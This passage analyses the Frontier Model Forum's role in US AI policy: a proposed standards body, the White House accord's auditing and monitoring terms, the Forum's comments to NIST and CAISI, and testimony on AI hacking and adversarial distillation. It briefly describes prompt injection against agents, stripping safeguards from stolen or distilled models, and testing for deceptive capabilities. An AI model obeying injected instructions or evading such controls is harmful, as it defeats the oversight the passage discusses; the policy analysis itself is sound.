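The idea originally gave government a larger role. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later be required to release a model in the United States. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy thought the proposal's general form reasonable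 but worried about who would pay. They compared companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

They proposed paying for the safety specifications entirely with money from outside the industry, and having AI companies fund shared testing tools instead. By that principle, the Forum should not write the specifications either, because its member firms fund it. It could still help build the tools, and the jailbreak framework is arguably a start.

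### The White House accord

The Forum has no visible role in the Joint Commitment that six companies made with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the signatories and main terms match those Duball reported. The companies agreed to put controls on their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor would then make its own assessment, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the arrangement.

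The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which is very close to the Forum's first mandate. But the Forum would have been an awkward host for those meetings, since its membership only partly overlaps with the signatories. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The heads of large companies could evidently reach an agreement with the president without going through the Forum.

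The accord had no timetable until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories have since agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a first review by a board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The Forum's 2025 technical report on third-party assessments covers much of what the audits involve, so the four signatories that belong to the Forum already have common guidance they could use.

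## What has the Forum told the US government in comments and testimony?

The Forum sent four of its five public comments to NIST or its AI institute and the other to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. As of September 2026, it listed no comments to the British government or the European Union.

### Five comments in eighteen months

In July 2024 US AISI published draft guidelines on the deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone to build weapons or attack computer systems. The draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), set out seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before they build a model to being open about how they manage it. In its reply on 9 September, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) praised the draft's attention to security and asked for more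 detail on marginal risk, the kind of outside experts developers should consult, the disclosure of test details, and the difference between a model and a system built on it.

US AISI then asked for evidence on specialised chemical and biological models, such as tools for designing proteins. The Forum works on general-purpose AI, so *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (Meserole, 2024), dated 3 December, concentrated on how the two kinds of model might interact. For example, a general-purpose model might help an untrained person use a specialist tool, or might operate the tool itself. Meserole recommended that experts describe specific ways an attacker could cause harm, identify the technical bottlenecks in each, and test whether AI removes them. Researchers had done very little of this for interacting models. Meserole also wanted research on whether general-purpose AI could help people hide the making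 of a biological threat or gain unauthorised access to specialist models.

Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In its *FMF Response* (2025), dated 14 March, the Frontier Model Forum asked for investment in the science of measuring AI's capabilities and risks, and for closer work with foreign testers such as UK AISI. It also supported voluntary tests by government experts before and after a model's release, reasoning that the government has intelligence about weapons that nobody outside it has.

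Later that year NIST sought views on an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) replied on 12 September that advanced general-purpose AI needed separate guidance in an appendix. It contrasted such AI with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its developers can say in advance what to test, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum recommended that NIST draw on practices like those in the Forum's technical reports on frontier AI frameworks and submit the result to the international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

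CAISI's questions about AI agents led to the most recent comment, which the Frontier Model Forum (2026) sent on 9 March. The Forum named four main dangers: agents that take harmful actions, agents that leak private data, attackers who tamper with a model during training, and companies that set agents up carelessly. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, makes the first two worse, and the Forum called it "currently unsolved". It asked for research and guidance on five subjects:

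- which tools an agent may use, and with what permissions
- how several agents can work together securely
- how to make agents resist prompt injection
- how to make them reliable enough for high-stakes work
- how to measure resistance and reliability in a repeatable way

Several requests recur across the comments:

| Request | Sept 2024 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | Sept 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
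| Judge marginal risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Consult scientific experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distinguish models from deployed systems | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invest in methods of measurement | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Support voluntary government testing | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Align international standards | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Forum's most consistent request is for scientific experts. For biological risks, it wants developers to consult experts such as virologists and microbiologists with laboratory experience, because they can judge whether a plan that looks convincing would work in practice. This is sensible, but such experts are scarce and may know little about how terrorists or criminals operate.

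In its 2024 comment, the Frontier Model Forum recommended evaluating both the bare model and the system a company sells. Companies usually add safeguards to a model before selling it, for example by adding text to a user's prompt or filtering the answers. Testing only the bare model may therefore exaggerate the danger of the product, while testing only the product would miss what a thief could do with the model after removing the safeguards.

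The Forum supported voluntary government testing in only one of the five comments, and did not argue there against compulsory tests.

### Marginal risk: a model against a web search

The Forum argues that evaluators should often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of other available tools. Its main example of such a tool is a search engine, which can also find dangerous information.

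In a hypothetical study, researchers ask volunteers questions about a hazardous laboratory procedure. One group can use only a search engine and answers 40% correctly. Another can also use a new AI model and answers 45% correctly. The model has added only five percentage points, although a score of 45% might look alarming by itself. If the search-engine group had scored 10%, the model would have added 35 points, which would be a much stronger reason for safeguards.

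A test score measures only part of the risk. NIST pointed out in its first draft that an attacker may also need equipment, materials and a way to spread the harm. A model might also raise the risk by making an attack cheap enough for many more people to attempt, even if it adds little to each person's ability.

In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum recommended comparing a system with "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools". This baseline could include a competitor's model. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already on sale, each release may appear to add little, even though the releases together have added a great deal to what people could do with a search engine. Developers could avoid this by also reporting a comparison with non-AI tools, but the Forum has not asked NIST to require both comparisons.

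The Forum does not want marginal risk used to assess every kind of risk. It accepts that for harmful bias, evaluators may care more about whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

### How much should developers reveal about their tests?

NIST's first draft recommended that developers share the methods and results of their safety tests. It also suggested documenting each method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The Forum agreed that openness was crucial for reproducing and validating results, but wanted NIST to emphasize its dangers more.

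The Forum gave three reasons for limiting disclosure. A detailed test can contain hazardous information, since a good question about making a weapon may show which steps matter. Attackers can study the tests to find ways around a model's protections. Published questions, even harmless ones, may also end up in the data used to train later models, which could then score well because they had seen the answers.

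But keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they were hard enough, whether the company graded the answers fairly, or whether it left out the most worrying tasks. These checks matter most when a company reports that its model is safe to release, because the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

As a compromise, the Forum suggested publishing some of the prompts and data and keeping the rest hidden. This would let outsiders check the style and difficulty of the test without exposing all of it. But the approach works only if the published part resembles the hidden part, and a company that chooses its own sample could publish the most reassuring questions. NIST's first draft had asked for a "representative subset" of the data, but the Forum left out the word "representative". An independent evaluator or a government institute could solve this by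 choosing the sample, or by inspecting the hidden questions in confidence.

### What NIST did with its misuse guidelines

US AISI published a revised draft in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) matches the Forum's requests most closely on marginal risk. In the first draft, NIST told developers to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker, but did not use the term. The Forum asked whether NIST meant marginal risk "explicitly". The 2025 version names marginal risk in its statement of scope and in its instructions for assessing risk.

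NIST's revised text matches the Forum's other three requests less closely. It now suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a larger system, which is close to what the Forum wanted, but the glossary does not define a system separately. The main text still refers to "relevant experts" without asking for scientific training. On disclosure, NIST kept the representative subset and the call for reproducible methods. It added that a developer might share sensitive details only with national security authorities, which meets the Forum's concern while still letting someone outside the company see them.

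None of this proves that the Forum changed NIST's position, but it probably added weight to a request that others were also making. Another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had already defined marginal risk in a report on open models, and the Forum quoted that definition in its own comment. The AI Alliance also wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback.

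### The Action Plan, testing and agents

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported work on the science of evaluating AI and gave CAISI a leading part in testing frontier models for national security risks. Both were consistent with the Forum's comment four months earlier. At a House hearing in June 2026, Meserole recalled that the Forum had asked for testing expertise within government and said it was pleased that CAISI had received this role (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Meserole did not claim that the comment had caused the decision. CAISI had already been industry's main contact for testing since it was renamed a month before the plan appeared.

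NIST's later work on testing matches the Forum's requests less closely. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework, which NIST opened for comment until 6 October 2026. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. It covers simple statistical models, large language models and agents alike, whereas the Forum had asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The method might still meet some of the Forum's concerns, because users can design harder tests for more capable models. ANSI does not say whether the framework developed from the 2025 outline.

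NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, three weeks before the Forum sent its comment on agents, which is a reason not to give the Forum much credit in this area. Later guidance could still reflect the comment, but that would be hard to tell because so many organisations made similar points.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) surveys the more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received on agent security. It reports broad agreement that the greatest threat was prompt injection through material an agent reads. According to the survey, the Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one fixed control outside the model, such as a rule that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's output. Many organisations wanted limits on agents' access to tools, and several wanted better ways to test agents. The survey also includes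 separate comments from five of the Forum's six member firms, all except Meta, an overlap similar to that in the Consortium.

The most common request in the survey was that NIST extend its existing guidance instead of building a new framework. Trade associations generally wanted that guidance to remain voluntary. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that NIST standards rarely stay voluntary in effect. Courts may use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require them. Technical advice to NIST can therefore affect what companies have to do, even if Congress passes no law.

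### Testimony to the House

Meserole testified on 4 June 2026 before the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The other witnesses were Sandra Joyce of Google, Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an executive order that, according to FGS Global (2026), set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models.

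Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models were impressive but "on trend". In early 2025, researchers had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. At the start of 2026 the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. Meserole also listed earlier cases of AI finding unknown flaws in real software: one in 2024, 15 in a Berkeley project in spring 2025, and about 20 by Google's Big Sleep agent that summer.

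This evidence supports the claim that experts could have seen the change coming, but it does not show that progress was smooth. SWE-bench Verified measures programming, which is related to hacking but different from it. The counts of flaws come from separate projects that involved different amounts of effort, so they do not form a proper trend. Cable told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos, and that developers had fixed only 6% of them. For the people who had to repair the software, the increase from about 20 to 1,500 in less than a year was sudden, whether or not forecasters had predicted it.

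Meserole wanted to persuade lawmakers that they needed earlier information. According to Hendrix, Meserole said this was the third time in three or four years that policymakers had been surprised by developments that experts expected.

Meserole also warned about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and it has many legitimate uses. The Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale against the stronger model's terms of service. The copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign governments could then use those abilities against American infrastructure, and if the developer releases the copy openly, criminals could use them too.

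Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months but now did so after about four to six, partly because of distillation. Meserole did not estimate how much distillation contributed, and foreign developers may also have improved their own methods. The Forum's members would benefit commercially if the government helped to stop others copying their models. That does not make the security argument wrong, but it gives lawmakers a reason to ask for evidence from people without the same interest. The committee evidently found the subject useful, since the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes Meserole twice, both times on distillation.

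Meserole recommended that the government respond by strengthening existing ways of sharing information before creating new ones. These included individual companies' voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the industry groups that exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and the Forum's own information-sharing agreement. Meserole argued that building on existing relationships would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch". This is plausible in an emergency, but the Forum's agreement currently passes nothing to governments, so strengthening it would not necessarily give lawmakers the earlier warnings that Meserole said they needed. By September, three member firms were reportedly planning a new institution themselves, the standards authority.

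In the rest of the testimony, Meserole recommended familiar security measures, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires. Many models now score so highly on public hacking tests that the results no longer show which is more capable, so Meserole also recommended harder tests based on realistic attacks, including studies of how much a model improves a human attacker's performance.

### Is this advocacy?

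Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not use his testimony to advocate or lobby for "specific policy measures", and cited the Forum's rule against lobbying. The testimony was restrained in some respects. He endorsed no bill, and when Representative Vince Fong asked whether the United States needed a strategy for open models, Meserole replied that the Forum worked on safety and security and could not speak about the development of models.

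Yet Meserole did recommend a direction for policy in his testimony. He advised Congress to build on existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels" and asked for clearer antitrust guidance, which would directly affect the Forum's work. He said that the Forum had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, then invited the witnesses to send him ideas for reform.

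The testimony is consistent with the Forum's policy if "specific measures" means particular bills or regulations, but not with a broader promise only to supply information. The five comments are even harder to describe as information alone, because in them the Forum repeatedly recommends what agencies should write, fund or study. This is not improper, since the agencies had asked for recommendations.

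At the hearing, the Forum did not say whether the government's checks on new models should be compulsory. Representative Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses that question, and Cable welcomed the voluntary approach. Meserole did not answer it, but praised CAISI's expertise when Magaziner asked which agency should do the checking.
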